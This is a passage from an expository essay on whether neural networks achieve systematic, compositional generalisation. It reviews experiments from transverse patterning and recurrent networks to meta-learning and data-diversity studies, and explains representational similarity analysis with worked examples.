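Niklasson and van Gelder replied more generally that similarity can explain systematicity in principle, and that experiments will show how much similarity a network needs. They had trained a network to turn "P implies Q" into "not P, or Q", and it succeeded with a letter, S, that was not in its training data. Hadley objected, among other things, that the vector for S happened to lie between those for P and Q.

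Bodén and Niklasson proposed that the context could create the missing similarity. Their network had learned that Ernie, a bird, could fly and that Bo, a fish, could not. It then received "Jack can fly", with an arbitrary vector for Jack. Correcting the error moved Jack's vector towards Ernie's. The sentence about the chair might likewise move "aka" towards the colours. Phillips replies that if this works, prior similarity does not explain it, because Jack's vector started out random. That is true, but a defender of similarity could accept it, because once Jack's vector is near Ernie's, similarity can still let the network apply what it has learned about birds to Jack.

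### Rock, paper, scissors

Phillips therefore needs a case in which similarity fails in principle, and he uses a task called transverse patterning. Each problem has three items that form a circle, so that A predicts B, B predicts C, and C predicts A. Rock, paper and scissors form the same kind of circle, with "beats" in place of "predicts". Once people have understood the pattern from a few problems, they need only one pair from a new problem to work out the other two pairs.

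Consider two new problems:

| Items | Pair given | Correct answer for "square" |
|---|---|---|
| triangle, square, circle | triangle predicts square | circle |
| triangle, square, pentagon | triangle predicts square | pentagon |

If a network starts both problems with the same weights, learns the same pair and then receives "square", it must give the same answer both times, and at least one answer will be wrong. Rearranging the vectors doesn't help, because any arrangement fixes the square's distances from the circle and the pentagon, while the right answer depends on which of them is present. In Phillips's terms, the task relates three items, but a distance relates only two.

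The network could hold several measures at once, such as one for the number of sides and another for roundness. Phillips answers that it would then have to choose between them, which would require a second example.

He also shows how the contextual approach could solve the task. Suppose the three items are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, for instance at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Turning the plane by 120 degrees then takes A to B, B to C and C to A. A network that had learned this rotation from earlier problems would only have to place the new items at the corners. Their original vectors would hardly matter, because the similarity is between the relations in different problems. Even so, the network might place the items so that the given pair is right and one of the others is wrong.

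The argument rules out similarity between items as a complete explanation, but it rules out fewer networks than Phillips suggests. The argument holds only if the network receives "square" alone. If the input also lists the other items, it differs between the two problems, and a network with fixed weights could learn to answer with the remaining item. The evidence about people is indirect. Phillips infers from their success with the four nonsense strings, which he considers the harder task, that they can transfer the pattern. The study of transverse patterning that he cites did not test transfer between problems.

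### Boy hears girl

Experiments with simple recurrent networks led to the same dispute about ordinary sentences. The networks read a sentence word by word and predicted what would come next.

Van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004), in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*, begin by calculating that the pattern of "John loves dogs and Mary loves cats" yields 10^18 sentences if each of its six places for nouns, names and verbs has 1,000 candidates. People can understand any of these sentences, but no learner could train on even 1% of them, so a learner must be able to recombine words without further training.

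To test this, they divided eight nouns and eight verbs into four groups and trained ten networks on sentences that each used words from only one group, such as "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat". They then gave the networks sentences that mixed the groups, such as "dog sees cat". This tests weak systematicity, the easiest grade on Hadley's scale, because every word stays in a position it occupied in training. They measured the share of the network's output that went to words of an impossible category, such as a verb where only a noun could follow. That share was .061 for the training sentences, .250 for mixtures of two groups and .309 for mixtures of four. On mixed sentences, the networks behaved much as they did after a random string of words, relying mostly on which words had followed each other in training.

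Van der Velde and colleagues added sentences that linked the groups, to address the possible objection that training had kept them apart. The networks learned "boy sees girl", "dog hears cat", "boy follows cat" and "dog loves girl" but failed on "boy hears girl".

These networks used an arbitrary code with one unit per word, so they had no similarity to exploit at the start. Van der Velde and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that if all nouns shared part of their vectors, a network would respond to the shared part and process every sentence as a sequence of nouns and verbs. It would handle "boy hears girl", but it could not tell "cat chases mouse" from "mouse chases cat", since both are noun, verb, noun. This doesn't follow, because similar vectors still differ. A network can use what "cat" and "mouse" have in common to predict that a verb comes next, and use their differences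 to record who is chasing whom. But it then has to keep track of which animal fills which role, and similarity between the animals does not help with that.

Frank (2006), in *Strong Systematicity in Sentence Processing by an Echo State Network*, got much better results on a harder test. An echo state network has a fixed random reservoir, like the one in the experiment with Bob and Jilly. In the training sentences, women and girls were always subjects, men and boys were always objects, and animals could be either. The 1,600 test sentences reversed the human roles and included embedded clauses, as in "boys that man likes see girl". A network that had learned the training sentences perfectly but could not generalise would score zero, and only 0.38% of the scores were negative.

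The network was weakest where it had to connect a verb with its own subject. Its average score was below .6 at four points in the test sentences. At each of these, it had received both a singular and a plural noun and had to predict a verb that agreed with the right one. After "boys that man likes", for example, the next verb must be plural because it belongs to "boys".

Brakel and Frank (2009), in *Strong systematicity in sentence processing by simple recurrent networks*, repeated the reversal with a standard network that trains all its weights. Ten networks averaged .906 on 10,800 test sentences, on a scale where 1 means that the predictions perfectly match the true probabilities. A baseline that predicted each word from the last few words, always using whichever number of preceding words worked best, scored .792.

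The words started with arbitrary codes, so any similarity came from training. Brakel and Frank found that, in the best network, the weights leaving the input units placed all the nouns in one cluster, although male and female nouns had never shared a role. They suggest that the animals linked the two groups. Female nouns and animals both appeared as subjects, so training moved their vectors together. Male nouns and animals both appeared as objects, so training moved their vectors together too. Since male and female nouns were both close to the animals, they were also close to each other.

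This is good evidence against the claim that a network with one unit per word can't be strongly systematic. It is weaker evidence that similarity alone is enough. The scale is lenient, because a network that never expected a woman as the object would still score about .77 directly after a verb. The bridge also requires words that occur in both roles, and there are no such words for "aka". Brakel and Frank predicted that more animal nouns would improve the results but did not test this.

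### What symbols leave out

Chalmers argues in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* that the critics' own alternative also has a gap. The structure of a classical symbolic expression reflects, at best, how its meaning is composed. "John loves Bill" and "John loves Mary" share parts, so a program can treat them alike. But the parts have no internal structure. Nothing in the symbols for "cat" and "dog" shows that cats are more like dogs than like elephants, and a program processing "hamster" for the first time can't use the symbol to infer what hamsters are like.

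In a network, every concept can have a vector with internal structure, and the vector for a hamster can fall near the vector for a mouse. Chalmers calls this deep systematicity, and it is close to what makes a representation analogical. He adds that well-placed vectors are not enough, because the network also needs processes that use them. He also suggests that evolution may have built in part of the classical kind of systematicity. An animal that could represent a tree to the left of a lake, but not a lake to the left of a tree, would be at a disadvantage in most environments.

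This reply widens the range of facts to be explained, but it does not resolve the mango example. Similarity between vectors explains how the hamster is placed, which symbols cannot explain, but it does not easily explain the use of "mango" as a colour, which symbols do.

Frank compared a recurrent network with a phrase-structure grammar, both trained on natural English, and questioned whether symbols guarantee systematicity in practice. If the grammar puts John and Mary in the same category, it must accept "Mary loves John" as well as "John loves Mary". To test the models on ungrammatical input, Frank swapped two randomly chosen words in each test sentence and repeated this up to nine times. An ideally systematic model would fail as soon as a sentence became ungrammatical, but both models got worse gradually, and their predictions correlated at about .9 even for the most scrambled sentences.

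Frank argues from this that if the grammar is systematic because it uses symbols, the network is nearly systematic too, and that if networks cannot be systematic, neither is this grammar. He cites Aizawa's point that symbols produce systematic behaviour only together with a suitable procedure for using them. In related studies, the network's predictions matched people's reading times better than the grammar's did.

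The comparison shows that the two kinds of model differ little on ordinary text, but it does not test the cases in dispute. The result is an average over more than 5,000 words from novels, few of which are likely to appear in a role as unusual as "mango" for a colour. Two models could agree on nearly all of these words and still differ completely on "aka".

### Binding without similarity

Phillips proposes a network with two components. An ordinary component would identify the topic as colour from familiar words such as "red", and a binding component would link that topic to whatever word came next.

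A network can bind two vectors by multiplying them. Suppose the vector for "colour" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the vector for "mango" is (2, 5). Multiplying each number in the first vector by the whole of the second gives two rows, (1.2, 3) and (1.6, 4). Multiplying the first row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, recovers the vector for "mango", (2, 5). This works for any second vector, including one for an unfamiliar word. To store several bindings together, the network needs the vectors for topics such as "colour" to be at right angles to one another.

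The designer of such a network builds in the binding, but Monner and Reggia, in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, argue that a recurrent network can learn it. Their network uses a related scheme that multiplies two vectors number by number. If "green" is (1, −1, 1) and the label of an object is (1, 1, −1), their product is (1, −1, −1). Multiplying this by "green" again restores the label, because each number in "green" multiplied by itself is 1. The network stores a scene as the sum of many such products. Each copy of the network trained on five million pairs of scenes and sentences, out of more than ten billion possible scenes. On average, the copies answered every question correctly in about 95% of new trials.

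Monner and Reggia found that the network had learned a variant of this scheme, in which the pattern used to ask about a property differs from the pattern used to recognise it in an answer. If other networks do something similar, Phillips is right that generalisation needs binding, but networks can learn binding without anyone having to design it.

The experiment supports this only in part. The network ignored word order, which it could do because the scene already showed which object was on top. It therefore did not have to make a distinction like the one between "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". The test scenes also contained only familiar shapes, colours and sizes, so nothing in them corresponds to "mango".

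### Pressure from language models

One of Phillips's assumptions holds less well for language models. His argument from transverse patterning assumes a network whose answer is a fixed function of the item it receives. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, but its input is all the preceding text. That text contains the word "aka", or all three shapes and the given pair, and the model can learn in training to copy from it. The vectors it computes for a word also change with the surrounding words, so the model does not have to keep the same arrangement of distances between vectors.

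The premise that only symbol systems rule out gaps is also open to doubt. The small transformer that Mondorf and colleagues described in 2026 handled new combinations without a built-in symbol system, although it may have learned one. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the large language models that failed the same test are also transformers. If transformers can turn out either systematic or unsystematic, their architecture alone does not determine which, and this is what Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise claims. But the small transformer's success suggests that the right training can make a network systematic even when its architecture does not guarantee it.

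## The view that architecture and training decide

The third position starts from contrasts such as the one between the small transformer of Mondorf and colleagues and the much larger language models that failed the same test. If a match between vectors and world were enough for generalisation, learners that receive the same vectors should generalise about equally well. They don't, so the architecture (how a network's units are connected) or the training must explain at least part of the difference.

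Frank's retraining of the earlier sentence network fits this argument, since only the training changed. But the argument only counts against the claim that the vectors supplied by the experimenters are enough for generalisation. A network also forms its own vectors in its intermediate layers, and a defender of the first view can say that some learners generalise better because their internal vectors match the world better. Scores on new sentences can show how much difference the learner makes when the supplied vectors stay the same, but they cannot rule out that explanation.

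### Seven architectures in one small world

Brasoveanu and Dotlacil provide the most direct test. Their 140 models had to turn sentences about the 2009 world into situation vectors, as the original network did. The models span seven architectures, including the simple recurrent network of 2009, two gated recurrent networks, and transformers.

A simple recurrent network passes its previous state through the same set of weights at every word, so each new word rewrites everything the network has stored. A gate lets the network decide how much to rewrite. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the rule for each number in the state is roughly:

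new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × proposed value

At each word, the network computes a new value between 0 and 1 for the gate z. Suppose a stored value of 1 means that the sentence is about Charlie, and the candidate value at each of the next four words is 0. After those words, the stored value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if z is 0.1 each time, and about 0.96 if z is 0.01. The other gated type, long short-term memory (LSTM), has separate gates for storing, forgetting and passing on information.

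A transformer compares the vectors of the words with one another and mixes them according to the results, without keeping a running state. Since this procedure ignores word order, the designer has to add information about position. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil used two common methods, one that marks each word's absolute position and one that rotates the vectors so that comparisons depend on the distance between words.

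A larger network might do better merely because it has more weights, so the experiments used architectures matched in size. In the 2025 version of the design, which had four architectures, every network had about 66,000 weights. The simple recurrent network had 178 intermediate units and the LSTM only 80, because an LSTM unit needs four sets of incoming weights where a simple unit needs one. The transformers had two layers of width 48. No way of matching is completely neutral, since equal numbers of weights mean unequal numbers of units, but this one doesn't give gated networks extra weights.

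The result could also depend on which sentences the experimenters happened to withhold. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil therefore used two complementary splits, so that models on one split trained on what the other withheld:

| Test level | Withheld in split 1 | Withheld in split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Charlie" with "soccer" | "boy" with "football" |
| Sentence | Charlie beating or losing to Heidi | Charlie beating or losing to Sophia |
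| Complex event | chess with "outside" | chess with "inside" |
| Basic event | Charlie with the doll | Charlie with the ball |

The second split would show whether Charlie and the doll were an unusually easy pair. Each split left about 6,500 training sentences. The 2025 design called for 20 models per architecture, with five random starting points for each split, both with and without an addition to the targets called entity vectors. The 140 published models also come to 20 per architecture.

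### Catching a network that knows only that someone won

To catch a network that has learned only that somebody won and somebody lost, Brasoveanu and Dotlacil also score competing events, which are of the same type as the event described but contradict it. For "Charlie beats Heidi", they include Heidi winning and Charlie losing. The measure of success is an advantage:

advantage = score of the described event − score of the competing events

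Suppose that each of the three people wins in a fifth of all situations, and that there is never more than one winner. A network that learns only that someone won will raise the probability it assigns to each possible winner from 0.2 to 1/3. "Charlie wins" and "Heidi wins" then both score (0.333 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.17, so the advantage is zero, even though Charlie's score alone would suggest modest understanding. A network that assigns a probability of 0.8 to Charlie's victory and 0.05 to Heidi's would score 0.75 and −0.75, giving an advantage of 1.5 out of a possible 2.

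The 2009 study used hand-picked competing events. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil turned the idea into a procedure that works for any sentence, which helped them expand the test. As with the older scores, though, a network can have a positive advantage and still assign the described event a low probability.

### The hardest test

Brasoveanu and Dotlacil found that architectures of matched size did about equally well on the easy tests but differed on basic events, the hardest level. At that level, both gated networks did significantly better than the transformers, but the simple recurrent network did not. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil conclude that gating is a critical factor.

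The pattern is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it. One group can differ significantly from the transformers while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other. The most direct test of gating is to compare the gated and ungated recurrent networks.

The network has to combine information about Charlie with information about dolls, and gates could plausibly help it do so. If they let it store the contribution of "Charlie" nearly unchanged until "doll" arrives, it can add the two, even though they never appeared together in training. In a transformer, how strongly one word affects another depends on a comparison between them, which may give a poor result for such a pair. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require altering the gates in a trained network.

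Difficulty also rose with the number of modifiers, the words and phrases that add details such as where or how someone plays. In the situation space, each added condition multiplies the membership values, so errors can build up. If a network produces each factor at 80% of its correct value, a combination of two comes out at 64% and one of three at 51%. The co-occurrence structure of the world is the same for short and long sentences, but the network has to combine more in long ones, so the network's design has more chances to affect the result.

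The ranking probably doesn't extend to all tasks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes an older experiment in which networks applied chains of operations, such as "repeat" and "swap", to strings of symbols. On pairs of operations withheld from training, a transformer did better than an LSTM and a convolutional network, which processes its input through small sliding windows. Editing strings mostly involves copying symbols from the input, which a transformer can access directly. This ability is less useful for filling in a 150-number situation vector.

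Gates are not sufficient either. Paperno (2018), in *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models*, found that LSTMs learned to combine meanings only with a well-paced curriculum, extensive training data and phrases they could interpret from left to right. In "Bob's friend's dog", a reader can identify Bob, then the friend, then the dog. In "the dog of the friend of Bob", the reader cannot identify the dog until the last word, and the LSTMs did not learn to combine meanings in that order.

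### What entity vectors add

Brasoveanu and Dotlacil added entity vectors to the targets of some of their models. In the 2025 design, these added 150 numbers about the individuals in the situation, such as Charlie, to the original 150. The models had to produce all 300 numbers, but the comprehension scores used only the original 150.

Entity vectors significantly improved the scores on basic events in most architectures, even though the entity outputs are not scored. Both halves of the output draw on the same intermediate layer. To produce the entity half, that layer must learn to encode who is involved, and the other half can then use the same information. Extra capacity is an unlikely explanation, because with an ordinary output layer the additional weights lead only to the entity outputs.

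The experiment also supports the first position, because adding structure to the targets improved generalisation while the architecture and the sentences stayed the same. The added structure differs from that of the original space, where "Charlie plays with the doll" and "Charlie plays with the ball" are separate basic events whose vectors overlap only because of the circumstances in which they occur. The entity half shows directly that both events involve Charlie. This is closer to the shared parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, and Brasoveanu and Dotlacil themselves read the result as support for formal semantics, which treats entities as basic.

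The gated networks gained the most from better targets. The structure of the targets therefore mattered, but the size of the gain seems to have depended on the architecture too. This suggests that a better target helps most when the network can retain the information that the target rewards.

### Building in the exchange of words

A more drastic way to show that architecture matters is to build the generalisation into it. Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020) that much of compositionality is a form of symmetry. They worked with SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into action sequences such as WALK WALK.

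A network f is equivariant to a swap s if it makes no difference whether one swaps before or after applying the network:

f(s(x)) = s(f(x))

Suppose s swaps "walk" with "jump" in the commands and WALK with JUMP in the actions. If the network has learned that "walk twice" means WALK WALK, the equation forces it to answer the swapped command, "jump twice", with JUMP JUMP. The network needs no example of "jump" in a longer command, and the vectors for the two verbs do not have to be close together, so one unit per word is enough.

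The drawback is that somebody has to tell the network which words are interchangeable, and a critic can fairly call this a rule that the designer has put in by hand. The approach also suits SCAN better than Bob and Jilly's world, because in SCAN any action that can be done once can also be done twice. Soccer and computer games are not interchangeable in this way, since swapping them in "they play soccer outside" turns a possible situation into an impossible one. A symmetrical architecture can help a network to parse such a sentence, but the network needs another source for the facts that distinguish the two games.

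### Practice at combining

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training of a standard transformer but not its architecture. They trained the network, which had about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. Each input contained a few study examples and a new instruction. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do the preceding thing three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. In the next task, the meanings changed. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to infer each new language from its study examples.

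This training makes it almost impossible for a word's stored vector to mirror its meaning, because words are paired with meanings at random. "Dax" stands for a colour in one task and an operation in another. If the network succeeds, it must be using the examples in the task. The experiment partly answers Phillips's question about "aka", since no lasting similarity between words could help. The vectors the network computes after reading the examples may still have useful relations to one another.

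For SCAN and COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, Lake and Baroni used a simpler method that kept exchanging the meanings of existing words. Here are the error rates on unseen combinations, averaged over five runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" known only on its own | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
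| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar structures with words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |

With ordinary training, the same architecture made no errors on a random sample of SCAN commands from the training distribution, but it failed on "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni also gave one of the invented languages to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the questions as the rules required. The best network answered 82.4% correctly when its answers were sampled from its own probabilities, and all of them when it gave its most probable answer. The perfect score is better evidence of systematicity than the similarity between the first two figures, because the training deliberately included human-like errors at about the rate that people made them.

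The method had an error rate of 100% on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that practice works when the new task resembles the practised ones, even if the test items are new. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the training supplied the ability that was to be explained. But they asked how a mind could become systematic, and practice is the right kind of answer, provided that people get enough of this sort of practice. Lake and Baroni concede that children do not learn from thousands of invented grammars.

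A less drastic change to training can also be enough. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) used small worlds in which actions lead from one state to another under fixed constraints. One constraint is that some actions undo others, so if going east leads from the first room to the second, going west leads back. Some networks learned to predict the state after each action, while others also had to predict where two actions in a row would lead, without seeing the state in between.

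Transformers generalised much better when trained on pairs of actions instead of single actions, predicting unseen transitions with at least 93% accuracy. Across several architectures, two-step training averaged 96% for constraints such as inverses, and extending it to four steps gave the same average. Two-step training probably helps because a network can store single transitions as unrelated facts, but to predict two steps it must represent the hidden state in a form from which it can take another step. Neither kind of training taught the networks about actions that return to their starting point after a fixed number of repetitions.

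In the world with inverses, transformers had learned every training transition after 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right. Researchers who compare architectures but stop training as soon as each network fits its training data may therefore mistake slow generalisation for an inability to generalise.

### More data, or more kinds of data?

Size is the most popular explanation for the success of language models, but for a long time the evidence was mixed on whether small networks fail because they are small. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training data helped with new combinations, but that they remained a challenge at every size tested. A transformer built by Mondorf and colleagues, with only 5.7 million weights, did about as well as a specially trained model with 8 billion.

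In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks by combining modules, each a set of weights for a small network. They trained a plain feedforward network to imitate the combined network, given a description of which modules were in use. With enough data, adding units or layers consistently improved its performance on combinations withheld from training.

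They also proved that a network can cover all the combinations without storing each one. For a given accuracy, the number of units it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three out of 32, so doubling the modules multiplies the combinations by almost nine but only about doubles the units. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, so the experiments test whether training will find it.

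The condition is that training covers the space of tasks. Every module has to appear, and no group of modules may appear only with its own members. The simple recurrent networks that failed on "dog sees cat" did not meet the second requirement, because van der Velde and colleagues had trained them on four separate groups of words. But those networks also failed on "boy hears girl" after other sentences had linked the groups, so such coverage is not always enough.

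Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, studied one of the COGS structures on which Lake and Baroni's network had failed. The training sentences contain phrases such as "the cake on the plate" only as objects. The test uses such phrases as subjects, as in "the pizza in the oven burned". A standard transformer got 0% right. Moisio and colleagues then used training data in which phrases of another kind, such as "a man painting the spaceship", appeared as both subjects and objects. Accuracy rose to 32%, although it varied widely between runs. When these added phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%.

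The contrast rules out the explanation that the network only needed to see longer subjects. The new phrases help when they share the object position with "the cake on the plate" and the subject position with the test items, because this overlap is evidence that all of them belong to one category. Words for animals may have had the same effect in Brakel and Frank's experiment, where they linked nouns that had never shared a role. If so, varied training works partly by making vectors similar, and the third position conflicts less with the first than it appears to.

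In a related experiment, Moisio and colleagues added 60% more sentences of the existing kinds, with different words, and accuracy hardly changed. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise attribute compositional generalisation in vision models more to the diversity of the data than to its quantity.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned a third of the commands that its vocabulary allowed. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned, compared with 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. Assuming that every combination was a valid command, the larger vocabulary gave it 60 training commands and the smaller one only 16, so either the variety or the number of commands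 could explain the difference.

*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) separates the effect of architecture from that of training data. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possibilities. If four verbs are equally common, the entropy is 2 bits. If one makes up 97% of the data and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. Across four architectures, generalisation improved as the entropy of the training data rose, regardless of the number of different examples.

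Redhardt and colleagues also varied the code that specified which modules the network should combine, which bears on how much the supplied vectors matter. Some codes listed the modules plainly, and others scrambled the information or gave only examples of the task. With 16 modules in combinations of three, the network generalised well with every code, scoring between 0.95 and 1, where 1 is perfect, although some codes required a larger network. When the network received only examples, a simple linear readout could not recover the modules from its input at all, but one applied to the activity of its third layer recovered them with a score of 0.90, so the network had formed an orderly code that its input did not provide.

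## How to check whether vectors mirror a domain

Redhardt and colleagues found order in a network's third layer by training a linear readout on its activity. Other researchers look for order in probabilities, distances or directions. The choice of test matters because the same vectors can pass one and fail another, and because researchers disagree about what the vectors have to match.

### A likeness between relations

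The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed in 1970 that researchers look for a second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match that preserves relations. In a first-order match, the representation of a square would itself be square. Shepard and Chipman required only that the representation of a square be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of, say, a green flash. Likewise, the vector for soccer has to be related to the vector for "outside" roughly as soccer is related to being outside, but it need not resemble soccer.

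Vectors can match a domain to different degrees. An arbitrary code only keeps different events distinct. A better code also gives each event the right nearest neighbour, and an excellent one puts all the distances between events in the right order.

Some relation among the vectors will always match the domain, so a match is informative only if the researcher chooses the relation, such as distance, without using the facts it is supposed to match. For example, a researcher could arbitrarily assign one unit to each event and call two of the resulting vectors "linked" if their events can happen together. The links would match the co-occurrences in the world perfectly, but only because the researcher used those co-occurrences to define them.

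Some philosophers require more than a match of relations. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), holds that such a match helps determine what a system represents only if the system exploits it, meaning that its processing is sensitive to the relation among the representations and the corresponding relation in the world matters for its task. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that the match must contribute causally to the system's success, so that a worse match would make the system do worse. The relation "linked" fails both conditions because nothing in a network responds to it. Distance can meet them only if the later layers respond similarly to nearby vectors.

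Many neuroscientists hold a similar view for practical reasons. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), they say a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Measuring vectors can establish only the first condition.

Even if a network uses the match between its vectors and a domain, that match does not determine what the vectors are about. If Bob and Jilly had exactly the same habits, swapping all the vectors for Bob's actions with those for Jilly's would leave every relation the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore distinguish relational grounding from referential grounding, which ties a representation to a particular thing in the world. They argue that referential grounding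 is the central problem and depends on a system's causal history. In a small world, the experimenter avoids the problem by deciding which vector belongs to which event.

### Probabilities read from the vectors

Situation vectors allow the most direct test. The experimenter reads off the belief value of each event given each other event and compares it with the true frequency in the observations. The 2009 world has 44 basic events, so there are 1,892 (44 × 43) conditional probabilities to check. The test checks "outside given soccer" and "soccer given outside" separately, so it detects one-way implications that a distance can't express.

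The average error should accompany the correlation, because vectors can correlate perfectly with the true probabilities and still be wrong. If three true probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the vectors give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation is 1 although every value is half what it should be. Brasoveanu found this kind of error in earlier situation vectors, which systematically underestimated probabilistic inferences.

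The correlation can also be high when vectors capture only how common each event is, not which events go together. Such vectors would give high values to common events and low values to rare ones, whatever the condition, and this would often be roughly right. A fairer test compares how much each event raises or lowers the probability of another, and these vectors would score zero on it.

The method does not work for most embeddings. In the belief-value formula, each number is a degree of truth between 0 and 1, but networks usually learn vectors with negative numbers. For example, the formula would divide by zero if the condition were the vector (0.5, −0.5).

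### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, works with any vectors. The researcher makes one table of the distances between things in the domain and another of the distances between their vectors, and correlates the two. *The topology of representational geometry* describes this comparison as a second-order isomorphism and credits Shepard and Chipman with the idea.

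*Representational geometry* explains that the geometry of two systems can be compared without working out which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates this with the urban layouts of Madison and São Paulo, which can be compared even though São Paulo is many times larger.

Here is a complete example with four events and eight observations:

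| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| soccer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hide-and-seek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let the distance between two events be the number of observations in which one is true and the other is not. Suppose that a network has learned the vectors (0, 0) for outside, (1, 0) for soccer, (0, 3) for hide-and-seek and (4, 3) for chess. A full distance table, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it, is square, symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so four items yield only six different numbers:

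| Pair | Distance in the world | Rank | Distance between vectors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside, soccer | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| outside, hide-and-seek | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| hide-and-seek, chess | 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| soccer, hide-and-seek | 5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| soccer, chess | 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| outside, chess | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 6 |

Tied distances share a rank. The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.85. To check whether a correlation that high could be luck, the researcher can shuffle the names of the vectors and recompute it. There are 24 ways to assign four names to four vectors. The true assignment gives the highest correlation, and the next highest is 0.65. But one of the 24 assignments has to come first, so even a perfect match on four items would have about a 4% chance of arising by luck. With ten items, there are more than 3.6 million assignments, and a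 match is much harder to get by luck.

The table for the world also depends on how distance is measured. In the example, hide-and-seek is equally far from "outside" and from chess, although it occurred once with "outside" and never with chess. Hide-and-seek and chess are fairly close under this measure because both are rare, so they are usually false together. A network could therefore match the table partly by encoding how common events are. One remedy is to divide the number of observations in which both events are true by the number in which at least one is true, and subtract the result from 1. The distance from hide-and-seek is then 0.8 to "outside" and 1 to chess.

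Other confounds are harder to remove because many things in a small world occur together. Soccer and "outside" co-occur in the world, and their names probably also appear in the same sentences, so a network that tracks only words could match the world's table quite well. Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at pairs for which they predict different distances. "Inside" and "outside" make a good test, because their vectors should be close together if the network tracks words and far apart if it tracks events.

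### Large differences and important ones

A distance adds up all the differences between two vectors, so large differences can mask small ones. Suppose a network represents four situations with two numbers each. The first number is 3 if the players are outside and −3 if they are inside. The second is 1 if Jilly wins and −1 if Bob wins. An output unit that uses only the second number will always give the right winner.

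By contrast, someone who saw only the RSA results would conclude that the network had not learned who wins. The distances between its vectors correlate almost perfectly with a table of whether two situations differ in place, but the correlation with a table of whether they differ in winner is −0.44.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports this kind of imbalance in trained networks. In the basic experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to compute two properties of them. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs. Each property had its own output, so neither mattered more to the task.

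Variance measures how widely the vectors spread out. Lampinen and colleagues report that, in the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Researchers often plot only the two directions in which vectors vary most. In such a plot, this network's vectors formed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and the hard property was invisible.

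RSA was misleading in the same way. Two networks that had each learned only hard properties looked less like each other than like a network that had learned only easy ones. Using angles instead of distances made little difference.

Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy properties first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part is that a hard property can have several good representations. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of Bob and Jilly is inside. Here are two ways to do it with two units:

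| Who is inside | Units for "at least one" and "both" | Units for "only Bob" and "only Jilly" |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Jilly | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

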